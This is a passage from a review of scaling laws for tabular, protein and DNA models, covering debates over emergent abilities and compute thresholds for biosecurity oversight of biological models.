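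Hog and colleagues measured this bias on 21 real datasets. They set one aside, used n of the others to pick the best run at each budget, and tested the chosen runs on the one set aside. They repeated this for every dataset and for many random selections of the others. When n was small, the chosen runs looked considerably better than they were. This gap fell below the ordinary error of the fitted law at n = 8 for log loss and at n = 20 for AUROC.

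They could use at most twenty, so the AUROC result only just qualifies. The thresholds also depend on how many runs a team compares, because comparing more makes it likelier that one scores well by chance. They aren't general rules for other kinds of data, but a smooth AUROC curve from six or seven clinical tasks deserves some suspicion if researchers also used those tasks to choose the models.

### Larger models

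*LimiX-2* gives the clearest evidence that size helps at a much larger scale. Its developers trained six versions with 12.5 million to 406 million parameters, keeping the recipe for data and training fixed. They scored each with Elo, a rating based on how often one model beats another across datasets. On TabArena the fit was

Elo = 1,950 + 45.7 × log₂(N/100)

with N in millions of parameters. Each doubling adds 45.7 points, which means that the larger model should win about 57% of comparisons with one half its size. Across the whole range the gain was 246 points, or a win rate of about 80%. On four other sets of tasks a doubling was worth 17 to 35 points, or a win rate of 52% to 55%.

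Elo has no maximum, so the straight line can keep rising indefinitely. Elo also measures how often a model wins, not by how much, so it can rise steadily while gains in accuracy shrink. The developers extend the line to 2 billion parameters, well past the size of their largest model.

These runs varied only model size, so they can't show the best way to split compute between model size and training length. *MegaTabICL*, a 2026 study, examines that split. Hog and colleagues list it among earlier studies of table models that they think did too little to check predictions outside the fitted range. Their own results suggest that the best split depends on the size of the synthetic tables.

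### More rows at use

Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, varied the number of training rows from 10,000 to about 10 million on eight real tasks, including flight delays, bank fraud and weather. The test rows stayed the same. In seven tasks they came from a later period than the training rows, and in the eighth they came from different search queries, so the models faced distribution shift, meaning that the test data differed from the training data.

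Given up to about 1 million rows, the foundation models generally improved with more rows, but they differed widely. TabPFN v3.5 and NVIDIA's Kumo models improved more consistently than the older TabPFN v3 and TabICLv2. On three tasks, some models levelled off or got worse as rows were added.

Models within the same family also gained different amounts from extra rows. Kumo comes in three sizes, pretrained on about 35, 71 and 137 million synthetic tables, and the larger versions didn't consistently gain more. TabPFN v3.5 and its faster variant also differed. The Kumo versions vary in both parameter count and number of pretraining tables, so the comparison can't show which of the two matters, but it does show that a scaling law for pretraining can't predict how well a model will use a longer table.

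Models trained separately on each table scaled more uniformly. Rubachev and colleagues fitted a power law with a floor to nine methods, including boosted trees and neural networks. On seven of the eight datasets, a single exponent for all the methods fitted almost as well as separate ones. Hestness and colleagues found the same pattern in other fields. For insurance pricing, however, *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) reports that TabM, an efficient ensemble of neural networks, consistently had the largest exponents.

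The shared exponents ranged from 0.006 for delivery times to 0.34 for financial market data. The market models had nearly stopped improving by 1 million rows despite their large exponent, because a steep curve reaches its floor sooner.

### When extra rows are out of date

To test stronger shifts, Rubachev and colleagues restricted three datasets to less relevant periods. For flight delays, they kept only training flights from March to December 2020, during the pandemic, and tested on flights in 2024. Beyond some point, giving TabPFN v3.5 more of the old rows made its predictions worse. Adding 5,000 to 40,000 rows from a more relevant period improved the predictions, especially when there were few old rows, but didn't stop this decline.

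A plain neural network that used the relevant rows only to choose its settings and decide when to stop training held steady or improved. The foundation model has no separate step like this. It takes in all the rows together, with nothing to mark some as more relevant to the present.

The shift over time also changed the best model size. Rubachev and colleagues trained 95,700 plain neural networks of different sizes. When the test rows came from the same period as the training rows, larger networks did better, and their advantage grew with the number of rows. When the test rows came from later periods, about 100,000 parameters were enough for most datasets. A network size chosen using test rows from the training period can therefore be too large for later data.

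### Boosted trees on large tables

Until recently, boosted trees were hard to beat on tables of any size. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) reported in *TabICL* that their foundation model beat CatBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, on 56 datasets with more than 10,000 rows. They pretrained the model on synthetic tables of at most 60,000 rows, but it could handle tables of 500,000.

By late 2026, LimiX-2 had an Elo of 1,963 on TabArena without tuning. The best boosted-tree entry, which combined several tuned LightGBM models, had 1,405. A gap of that size implies that LimiX-2 would win about 96% of comparisons between the two.

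That benchmark's datasets have at most about 100,000 rows, so it leaves the question open for very large tables. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) report in *TabICLv2* that their newer model handles a million rows with less than 50 GB of GPU memory. Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, describes a mode for 10 million rows in *Introducing Scaling Mode for TabPFN*, a thousand times the limit it recommended for TabPFNv2. Rubachev and colleagues put the practical limit for foundation models at about 1 million rows, because larger tables require sampling the rows or retrieving only the relevant ones. For that reason, they didn't rank foundation models against trees.

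At around 10 million rows, trees and neural networks trained on the same table had similar errors. For delivery times, XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, had an error of 0.5380, and the neural network TabM had an error of 0.5384. For cooking times, XGBoost's error was 0.4769, while TabPack, a set of neural networks trained together with different settings, reached 0.4753. Increasing the number of rows from 10,000 to 9 million cut XGBoost's error on cooking times by only 2.5%.

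Computing time may therefore decide the choice. On the full cooking-time data, searching for settings and training took 24 hours for XGBoost and 6 hours for TabPack. A foundation model skips that step but has to process the labelled rows to make predictions. Ma and colleagues found that trees, once trained, often predict about ten times faster than TabDPT, an advantage when a company scores new rows of the same table every day.

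## Whether abilities appear suddenly at a certain scale

Most of the loss curves for patient records, proteins, DNA and tables are smooth, so a developer can roughly forecast the loss of a larger model. Research on text suggested that practical abilities might be harder to forecast, because a model may fail a task completely at one size and do it well at the next.

### The claim about text

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from small models would not predict it. One of its examples, described in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), is a set of modular arithmetic questions. Small models seem unable to answer them, but accuracy suddenly begins to rise after about 10²² FLOP of training.

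Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the scoring rule creates these sudden jumps in ability. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their central claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities" while continuous metrics show steady improvement.

Suppose an answer has 20 parts, such as the digits of a long sum, and counts as correct only if every part is right. If a model gets each part right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p²⁰.

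| Accuracy on each part | Wrong parts per 100 | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40 | 0.004% |
| 0.80 | 20 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 5 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 82% |

If each tenfold increase in compute halves the errors, the first four rows are equally spaced points on an ordinary power law. On a test of 100 questions where an answer counts only if all 20 parts are right, the first model would almost certainly get none right and the second about one, so the ability would seem to appear suddenly at the third or fourth model. The jump is gentler if a model's errors cluster, so that it tends to get all 20 parts right or many of them wrong.

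Steady progress can produce a jump, as the reply explains, but the jump may still matter to users. A long sum with one wrong digit is useless to someone who needs the correct total, so that person does gain an ability quite suddenly. The jump is easier to forecast, though, because accuracy on each part improves long before the whole-answer score does.

### Jumps that remain under a smoother score

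Later experiments found that some jumps remain when researchers change the score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked language models during training on the multiple-choice benchmarks MMLU and C-Eval. It measured accuracy and two continuous scores, the probability given to the correct choice and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities). All three measures improved markedly only once pretraining loss had dropped below a certain level.

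A second kind of evidence comes from training the same model many times. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared runs that differed only in their random seeds, on tasks such as adding numbers longer than those in training. To avoid an all-or-nothing score, it measured each model's highest loss on any single token of the answer. The runs still fell into two groups, those that had learned the task and those that had not.

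This result means that an apparent threshold in model size could partly reflect chance. Suppose that 10% of runs learn a task at one size, 50% at the next and 90% at the one after. The chance of success rises steadily, but a developer who trains one model at each size will see a sudden jump, and a second developer may see it at a different size. Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, confirmed the randomness across seeds on Pythia, a family of language models, and found that the training step at which an ability appears is random too. They also used a continuous measure, the probability of the correct token.

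Some tasks require a minimum model size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies a retrieval problem that a transformer can't solve at a given difficulty without enough layers, however performance is scored. The task is artificial, so the result shows that real thresholds can exist but not how common they are.

Researchers can sometimes predict a jump in ability from changes inside the model. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) followed 30 small language models with identical settings as they learned induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. A component that looks back one token always forms first, and its timing predicted when induction would appear in each run, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median lead time was 975 training steps, or about 15% of the run.

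That signal failed in an artificial language where looking back one token was useful in itself, giving a false alarm in all ten runs that the researchers had prevented from learning induction. A stricter rule that combined several signals gave no false alarms, but finding such a rule requires knowing how the ability works, which nobody knows for most abilities of large models.

So the 2023 reply was right about many jumps but not all of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise attributes many reported jumps partly to the choice of metric or to mixtures of tasks, and others to real transitions. How well anyone can forecast the real transitions is still in dispute, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

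### Protein structure, one protein at a time

The clearest jumps outside text come from predicting the shape a protein folds into. In *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic-level protein structure with a language model*, Lin, Akin and colleagues (2023) trained the ESM-2 models only on protein sequences. They then used known structures to train a separate network that converts each model's internal representations into atom positions. They tested it on newer structures and scored its predictions with the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1.

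Average accuracy rose with model size. The 15-billion-parameter model scored 0.72 on the CAMEO test set and 0.55 on CASP14, a harder one. Those scores are 14% and 17% higher than the 150-million-parameter model's, so the smaller model scored about 0.63 and 0.47. Average accuracy had an almost perfect negative correlation with perplexity on held-out sequences (−1.00 for CAMEO and −0.99 for CASP14).

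Individual proteins behaved differently. The table tracks two that Lin and colleagues chose as illustrations. The error is the typical distance between predicted and true atom positions in ångströms (an atom is one or two ångströms across), and the model's perplexity is measured on that protein alone.

| ESM-2 size | 7QQA, error | 7QQA, perplexity | T1056, error | T1056, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
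| 8 million | 7.7 | 12.5 | 4.4 | 11.5 |
| 35 million | 7.0 | 11.3 | 3.9 | 10.9 |
| 150 million | 3.2 | 6.8 | 4.5 | 9.6 |
| 650 million | 2.9 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 8.0 |
| 3 billion | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| 15 billion | 2.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.1 |

The error on 7QQA halves between 35 million and 150 million parameters and barely changes afterwards. The error on T1056 barely changes until the last increase in model size. The error is measured as a distance, which is continuous and has no pass threshold, so the scoring rule can't have produced these jumps.

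Perplexity on each protein drops at the same step up in model size as the error. For T1056, the last step lowers the loss by 1.16 nats per letter, more than twice the 0.50 nats by which the average loss falls between the 8-million-parameter and 15-billion-parameter models. The average can be smooth because different proteins improve at different model sizes. A smooth loss curve is therefore no evidence that a model's ability on one protein will improve smoothly.

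Some of this may be chance. Hou and colleagues found that copies of one model with different random seeds differed by as much as 1.2 nats on a single protein. The drops for 7QQA and T1056 are no larger than that. Retraining ESM-2 several times at each size would show whether 7QQA reliably needs 150 million parameters.

### Folding rules or family statistics

Lin and colleagues found that ESM-2's predictions for proteins with many related sequences in the training data stopped improving at smaller model sizes, while predictions for proteins with few kept improving as the models grew. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, take this as a sign that ESM-2 hasn't learned the physics of folding, which doesn't depend on how many relatives a protein has.

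One test used 18 shortened proteins. Cells sometimes skip part of a gene and make a protein that lacks a piece of its folded core and so probably can't fold normally. ESMFold, the structure predictor built on ESM-2, still tended to give these proteins the full-length shape with a piece missing. For a form of the muscle protein myoglobin that lacks two helices, its prediction matched the rest of the normal structure to within 0.81 ångströms. This left water-repelling surfaces exposed that the missing helices would normally cover. AlphaFold2, which reads an alignment of related sequences, made the same mistake.

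The team then hid all of a sequence from ESM-2 except two 11-letter segments that touch in the folded protein, and gradually revealed the letters next to them. With about 16 letters revealed on each side, the model recovered half of the contacts. Revealing the same number of letters at random positions was about a third as effective. For one bacterial protein, increasing the number of neighbouring letters revealed on each side from 13 to 14 changed the model's prediction from no contact to complete contact.

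These jumps occur as the model is given more of the sequence, not as the model grows, but they suggest how it works. ESM-2 seems to recognise a pair of short motifs and look up stored statistics on how the two vary together across evolution. A larger model can store more such pairs, which would explain why the structure of a single protein can appear all at once, and why the gain comes only at larger sizes for proteins with few relatives. These statistics are still useful for predicting natural structures, but they give little reason to expect a larger model to generalise to proteins unlike any in its training data.

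### Tuning ESM3 on hard design prompts

ESM3, the protein model that also trains on structure and function, comes in three sizes. In *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024) tested how well each size could design proteins around 46 binding sites, the small groups of atoms that hold another molecule. The prompt gave the positions of amino acids that are close together in the folded protein. A site counted as solved if at least one of 128 designs placed the atoms within 1.5 ångströms and was predicted to fold with high confidence.

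For preference tuning, each model then generated many designs for other prompts, ESM3 scored them, and further training made the model more likely to produce the good designs than the bad ones.

| Model size | Solved before tuning | Solved after tuning | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 9.5% | 18.8% | 9.3 |
| 7 billion | 19.0% | 37.4% | 18.4 |
| 98 billion | 26.8% | 65.5% | 38.7 |

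Biohub describes the ability to solve these tasks as emerging with scale. But before tuning, the smallest model already solved some of them, and the success rate rose by less than 8 points between 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. The gap between model sizes became large only after tuning.

How much more the largest model gained from tuning than the smallest depends on the measure, as in the dispute over text. In percentage points, the largest model gained four times as much. As a ratio, tuning multiplied the share of sites solved by 2.0, 2.0 and 2.4, from the smallest model to the largest. Counting a site as solved if any of 128 attempts succeeds also magnifies small differences. If all sites were equally hard, a model that succeeds on 0.1% of attempts would solve 12% of sites, and one that succeeds on 1% would solve 72%. Under that simplified assumption, the largest model still gained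 more. Tuning raised its success rate per attempt by a factor of 3.4, from about 0.24% to 0.83%, and the smallest model's by a factor of 2.1, from about 0.08% to 0.16%.

The results also depend on computer predictions, because Hayes and colleagues used ESMFold to judge whether each design had succeeded and did not make these proteins in a laboratory. They did make fluorescent proteins, including a bright one that differs from its closest known relative at 96 of 229 positions, but those designs started from the untuned 7-billion-parameter model. The fluorescent proteins show what ESM3 can do, but not whether its size was necessary.

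The tuning experiment is still a useful warning that tests can underestimate what a model can do. Tests of the untuned models would have put the largest only 8 points ahead of the middle one, though the largest was capable of far more. Similarly, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, text models' ability to add large numbers jumped when users prompted them to work step by step, with no gradual improvement from scale beforehand.

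### Three meanings of threshold

Researchers and users call three different things a threshold, and each calls for different evidence.

The dispute over text concerns thresholds at which **a score jumps**. Showing such a jump requires a continuous score and several training runs at each size. Some curves outside text and proteins look like jumps. Waxler and colleagues' clinical curves are S-shaped, and steeper on some tasks than on others. Hog and colleagues saw a sharp rise in table models, but it came from fixing the size of the training tables, not from a threshold in scale. For DNA, Evo 2 recognises disease variants far better than Nucleotide Transformer does, but the two differ in training data and design as well as size.

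A model's performance plateaus when its training data run out, and more data can move that point. In *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, slides on Biohub's 2026 preprint of the same name, Yoo attributes ESM-2's plateau in contact prediction to its training set of about 50 million sequences. ESM-2's successor, ESM Cambrian, was trained on 2.8 billion. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* reports that the precision of predicted contacts rises steadily with compute up to the largest model, which has 6 billion parameters, and that projections from smaller runs predicted the results. The compute ranged from 1.26 × 10²² to 2.37 × 10²³ FLOP, according to the model card, Biohub's *ESMC 600M*. The 600-million-parameter version rivals the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2.

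More data probably explain much of that improvement, since Cheng and colleagues also stopped a large protein model from overfitting by adding sequences. But Biohub changed the network and the training recipe too. Biohub uses "emergence" for the growth of structural information in these models, which is smooth and predictable, the opposite of what Wei and colleagues meant by the word. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes a third use, in which some papers apply the word to any ability that developers did not explicitly train a model to have.

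**The minimum score for practical use** depends on the user. Biologists usually count a predicted fold as correct if its TM-score is at least 0.5. On CASP14, ESM-2's average was about 0.47 at 150 million parameters and 0.55 at 15 billion, so it passed 0.5 somewhere between those sizes, without any jump. The ability would then have appeared for a biologist who needs only the overall fold, but not for a drug designer who needs each atom of a binding site in the right place.

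## Forecasting biological capabilities from training scale

Forecasting what a larger biological model will be able to do takes three steps. A forecaster estimates the model's loss from its training compute, then its score on a task from that loss, and finally what people could achieve with a model that scores that well. Each step adds error. Governments have nonetheless used training compute alone to decide which biological models need oversight.

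### From compute to loss

Of the steps in these forecasts, predicting loss from compute has the best evidence. Fitted laws have predicted the loss of text and table models left out of the fit to within a few percent, usually at about ten times the compute of the largest model in the fit. Forecasts in biology often extrapolate much further. Cheng and colleagues' protein sweep stopped at 10²¹ FLOP, while the largest biological models have used over 10²⁴.

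To see why distance matters, suppose that a team trains models over a hundredfold range of compute. C is the compute in multiples of the smallest run, and the smallest run has a loss of 1. Two formulas fit the results almost equally well:

L = C^(−0.10)

L = 0.3 + 0.7 × C^(−0.163)

| Compute, C | Loss without a floor | Loss with a floor of 0.3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | none |
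| 10 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.63 | under 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 49% |

Between 1 and 100 units of compute, where the team has data, the curves with and without a loss floor differ by at most 2%, which ordinary variation between runs could hide. At a million units, the curve with a floor predicts a loss about 50% higher. The curves differ even more in the compute needed to reach a given loss. A loss of 0.40 takes about 9,500 units without a floor and about 153,000 with one. A loss of 0.25 takes a million units without a floor and is impossible with one.

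One extra run at C = 1,000 would probably distinguish the two forecasts, which differ by 5% there. Few biology groups have published such a run. Biohub reports that its projections for ESM Cambrian were accurate, but the compute used to train those models spanned only a 19-fold range.

The fitted floor is especially uncertain for proteins, where a larger model from Cheng's team later reached a loss below it. A fitted law also describes only one training recipe on one dataset, and both can change, as they did between the two Cosmos studies of health records.

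### From loss to a score

Suppose that the same team cares about a task on which the success rate follows an S-shaped curve, like the ones Waxler and colleagues fitted to clinical predictions:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(20(L − 0.42)))

The constants 20 and 0.42 are invented. At C = 100, both formulas give a loss of 0.63 and a success rate of about 1.5%. At C = 10,000, the success rate is 61% without a floor and 33% with one, so a modest difference in predicted loss leads to a large difference in predicted ability. In practice, forecasting would be harder because the team wouldn't know the constants. If every model it has trained succeeds less than 2% of the time, it can learn almost nothing from those results about where the curve turns upward.

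Some scores don't improve as loss falls. Beyond a certain size, protein models get worse at ranking mutations even though their loss is lower, so a forecaster who assumed that lower loss always helps would have predicted an improvement instead of a decline.

That decline can be corrected without retraining. *From Likelihood to Fitness* attributes it to shared ancestry and uneven sampling of species, which distort a model's likelihoods more as the model grows. The paper corrects for this by averaging a model's scores over related sequences, after which the largest models rank mutations best. A forecast based on the uncorrected scores would have been accurate for the raw models but would have underestimated how well users could rank mutations with them.

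*A General Harness for Protein Foundation Model Fitness Prediction* (2026) also starts from models' existing predictions. Its method improved all 71 model configurations tested, raising rank correlation on ProteinGym by an average of 0.068. That is more than the 15-billion-parameter ESM-2's lead over a simple table of letter frequencies. *Compressing the collective knowledge of ESM into a single protein language model* (2026) takes a third route, using ESM models to train one another, and disputes the view that sequence-only models have reached their ceiling. Measuring only the compute of the original training run would miss all of these gains.

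### From a score to practical use

The reliability of a benchmark score depends on the accuracy of its answer key. Mungall and Joachimiak (2026) ran into this problem in *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* when they tested several models on kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules. Of 20 proteins that a curated database lists as inactive kinases, the three strongest models called 18 or 19 inactive, which looks like excellent performance.

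A published experiment contradicts the names of at least two of the 20 proteins. Researchers purified the kinase parts of two plant proteins and found that both attached phosphate to themselves. All three models called both proteins inactive, which matches the database but not the experiment. In most of their answers, the models also gave the protein a name containing "inactive" or "pseudokinase", so the test largely measured whether they remembered the database entry.

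Protein engineers often want to combine many mutations, but most benchmark experiments measure one or two at a time. *Simple baselines rival protein language models in mutation-dense design of function tasks* tested whether models could extrapolate from variants with few mutations to variants with many, and found conventional methods competitive with protein language models.

Someone also has to make the protein and show that it works, which depends on skills, materials and repeated experiments that no sequence benchmark measures. Harmful and helpful uses both require this. This step has the least data of the three because few groups have made and tested designs from models of several sizes, as Profluent did with ProGen3.

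### How much compute biological models use

Forecasts also need an estimate of how fast compute will grow. The research group Epoch AI keeps the main public record of training compute. Its *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* estimated that training xTrimoPGLM, the 100-billion-parameter protein model, took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. That is roughly the compute used to train GPT-3, a text model released three years earlier.

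The table compares this with larger and smaller models. The smallest is Proust, a next-letter protein model that Eris (2026, *No Generation without Representation*) trained in 40 GPU-hours. The compute figures for Proust and Evo 2 come from C = 6ND. The developers of ESM3 and ESM Cambrian reported their own figures, and Epoch AI estimated the other two.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to 10²³ |
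|---|---|---|---|
| Proust | 309 million | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 1/1,600 |
| ESM-2 | 15 billion | at least 10²² | at least 1/10 |
| ESM Cambrian | 6 billion | 2.4 × 10²³ | 2.4× |
| xTrimoPGLM | 100 billion | 6 × 10²³ | 6× |
| ESM3 | 98 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 11× |
| Evo 2 | 40 billion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 22× |

Epoch AI's first analysis found that the compute used to train biological sequence models had grown 8- to 10-fold a year for six years. A later analysis of 361 models separated protein language models from specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predict one property like structure. It found that growth slowed to 3.7-fold a year among the largest protein language models around May 2021, and to 2.2-fold among specialised models around May 2022. Villalobos and Atanasov, who announced the expanded dataset, also describe fast scaling from 2017 to 2021 followed by a notable slowdown.

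These rates are based on little data. Only 163 of the 361 models had compute estimates, and the trend lines use 18 protein language models and 17 specialised ones. The 3.7-fold rate has an uncertainty range of 2.0 to 6.0. It falls to 2.7 if the ten largest models at each date are used instead of the top four, with a range of 0.7 to 8.3, where values below 1 mean that training compute shrank. The slowdown is also uncertain, because steady growth fitted some resampled versions of the data better.

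That uncertainty affects any forecast with a date. If C grows 3.7-fold a year, going from C = 100 to C = 10,000 in the example above takes about 3.5 years. It takes 2.6 years at 6.0-fold growth and 6.6 years at 2.0-fold growth.

Data grow much more slowly than compute. Epoch AI found that MGnify, a large metagenomic protein database, grew by 20% between 2022 and 2023, while the better-annotated UniProtKB grew by 6.7%. If compute rises 3.7-fold a year, Cheng's exponents imply that a compute-optimal next-letter model needs about 74% more tokens each year, and a masked model about 35% more.

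Unused sequences can cover the difference for a while. Epoch AI estimated the public stock at about 7 billion protein sequences, ten times what the leading models had used at the time. ProGen3 has since trained on 3.4 billion proteins, so much of that stock may already be used, although private collections are larger. A forecast that extends the compute trend for a decade also has to assume that new sequences, repeated data or some other source will provide enough training data.

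### The threshold of 10²³ operations

In October 2023 President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which required US developers of the largest AI models to tell the government about their cybersecurity, their risk management and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. The general threshold for reporting was 10²⁶ operations of training compute, but it was a thousand times lower, 10²³, for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". Both thresholds were interim, to apply until the Secretary of Commerce issued a definition.

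The order cited the risk that a model could make it much easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use biological and other weapons of mass destruction. Paul Scharre, commenting for the Washington think tank CNAS (2023), explained that the definition included models with safeguards because the training that makes them refuse dangerous requests can be removed for a few hundred dollars. CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, noted that the lower threshold for biological models put them under more oversight than general-purpose ones. The order also called for screening of DNA orders in federally funded research, which addresses a physical step that models cannot perform.

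The order gives no derivation of its 10²³ threshold for biological models. The largest such model in Epoch AI's data, xTrimoPGLM, was about 170 times below 10²⁶, so the rule needed a lower threshold to cover biology. xTrimoPGLM exceeded the 10²³ threshold six-fold, and over a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Executive Order 14409 followed in 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the new order's cybersecurity provisions create a category of covered frontier models and expand voluntary national-security oversight of them, but do not require licences or advance approval.

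The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can designate smaller models on other grounds. The Commission's 2025 guidelines use 10²³ for a different purpose, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The other criterion is the ability to generate language, or images or video from text, so a model that writes only protein or DNA sequences wouldn't normally qualify. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Neither law sets a lower limit for biological data, and every model in the table above falls below both laws' thresholds.

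### Does compute measure risk?

Compute is a practical trigger for oversight. A developer knows how much a run will use before training starts, and an inspector can check that figure against the number of chips and the length of the run. Using compute also doesn't require advance agreement on which test would reveal a dangerous ability. This is useful because tests can understate what a model can do, as they did for the largest ESM3 model before tuning. Scale also improves some abilities, including generating more varied proteins and predicting contacts.

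A small model can match a large one on a given task. The mutation rankings of Proust, a protein model, had a correlation of 0.390 with the laboratory measurements in ProteinGym. ProGen2 scored 0.391 with 6.4 billion parameters, 20 times as many as Proust. Eris attributes Proust's result to network design changes already developed for text models, and estimates that masked models with similar scores used 50 to 200 times the compute. A rule that applied only above 10²³ training operations would not have covered Proust, which used 1,600 times less.

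The information a model receives can matter even more. GPN-MSA, which takes an alignment of many species' genomes as input, beat Evo 2 on human disease variants after about 20 GPU-hours of training, or about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations even at a generous 10¹⁵ per second. Laboratory measurements also help more than increasing model size, and small models can learn from them.

A compute threshold set for the largest sequence models will also tend to miss specialised models, whatever their task. According to Epoch AI, the largest protein language models use about ten times the compute of the largest specialised ones, yet AlphaFold is a specialised model. General-purpose models, including ESM3 and Evo 2, make up only about 13% of Epoch AI's biological database, and most of the rest do narrower tasks.

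A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. Epoch AI counted Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10²⁶ operations, and projected about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Meanwhile, a model that once needed 10²³ operations may later need far fewer to do the same job. A regulator would have to raise the threshold to limit paperwork but lower it to keep covering models with the same abilities.

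These objections are stronger against using compute to measure danger than against using it to choose which models to test, as long as testers also include some smaller models.

### Controlling the data instead

Some researchers would rather restrict the small part of biological data that could contribute most to misuse. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels. A dataset's level depends on how much training a model on it would probably add to the model's dangerous abilities, and higher levels carry stricter restrictions. The proposal also covers new pathogen data as laboratories produce them. More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on such data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) compares the scheme to the handling of sensitive health records, and reports that the researchers who proposed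 it want most biological data to stay open.

There is evidence that leaving data out of training removes abilities. Evo was trained without human or animal DNA and failed to predict the effects of mutations in human proteins. Excluding viral proteins would also shrink a training set only slightly, since they make up about 2% of the entries in UniProtKB and only some of them come from pathogens. If the data exponent is about 0.3, as on text, training on 2% fewer tokens raises the part of the loss that depends on data size by about 0.6%.

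This arithmetic also shows why compute is a poor guide here. Two models could be trained with the same compute and reach almost the same average loss, yet differ greatly in what they can do with the excluded sequences.

Excluding data from training is a weaker safeguard when the developer publishes the model. Epoch AI notes that most biological sequence models have freely downloadable weights, so anyone who has the excluded data can continue the training, much as Scharre warned about refusals. Rules on what developers must exclude therefore depend on also controlling access to the data. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity programme has also proposed managed access to the AI tools themselves, which would limit who can use the riskiest ones.

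Restrictions can also slow legitimate science. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a University of Virginia researcher who supports both proposals, examines how the data levels would have worked early in the outbreak. Scientists around the world needed data on the new virus quickly, and taking weeks to approve access would have done harm. A workable scheme therefore needs a fast route for emergencies.

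### General-purpose models

The 2023 order's biological threshold applied only to models trained mainly on biological sequences. Epoch AI pointed out early that this left out general models trained on large amounts of biological data. Training a general model with 10²⁵ operations uses around ten trillion tokens, so the data could include all 7 billion known protein sequences, roughly 2 trillion letters, and still be mostly text. Meta had already used over 10²³ operations to train Galactica, a science model whose data included some protein and DNA databases.

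By 2026 some general-purpose models had learned a lot about protein sequences. Mungall and Joachimiak describe a November report by Tu and Chen, who tested models on proteins from little-studied families. Two of Anthropic's Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, predicted the next amino acid about as well as dedicated protein language models. Models from other companies showed little or no such ability. Tu and Chen conclude that Anthropic trained Claude on protein sequences at scale, while Mungall and Joachimiak draw no conclusion about training.

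PG-LLM, a benchmark that Arora, Chen and colleagues first posted in July 2026, tests a more useful skill. They gave 13 general models a protein's natural sequence, a description of a laboratory experiment and a list of variants to rank. The models had no tools, alignment or structure. Of the 276 tasks, 217 came from ProteinGym and 59 from recently published studies, which are less likely to have been covered in the models' training data. According to Mungall and Joachimiak, the best general model beat most predictors that use only the sequence but fell short of the leading specialist model.

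A general model ranked mutations better than most protein models built for sequences, but its compute would not appear on any scaling curve for proteins. This complicates any forecast based on biological training runs.

In their own tests, Mungall and Joachimiak had the models annotate proteins from sequence alone. Gemini 4 Neon is from Google, and Opus 4.6 is an older Claude model.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Gemini 4 Neon | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
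|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins with a domain family named correctly, of 45 | 7 | 20 | 35 | 39 |
| Shuffled sequences wrongly given a domain, of 60 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct long-range contacts, 12 new structures (chance is 2%) | 8% | 28% | 19% | 37% |
| Function named correctly, of 12 | not graded | 2 | 4 | 5 |

A domain is a section of a protein that folds and often works as a unit. The 12 new structures had no close match among structures released before June 2026. Shuffled sequences serve as a control, because a model that merely guesses common domains will predict them in shuffled sequences too.

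A clever control used enzymes with one changed amino acid. Fable 5.2 classified only 3 of 58 altered enzymes as active when the change was at a catalytic position, where the enzyme does its chemistry, but all 58 when the same kind of change was at a position with no known function. Opus 5.5 classified 8 and 58 as active, respectively. Both models were therefore responding to the position of the change and not just to an unfamiliar sequence, although Mungall and Joachimiak did not check in a laboratory that the altered enzymes had stopped working.

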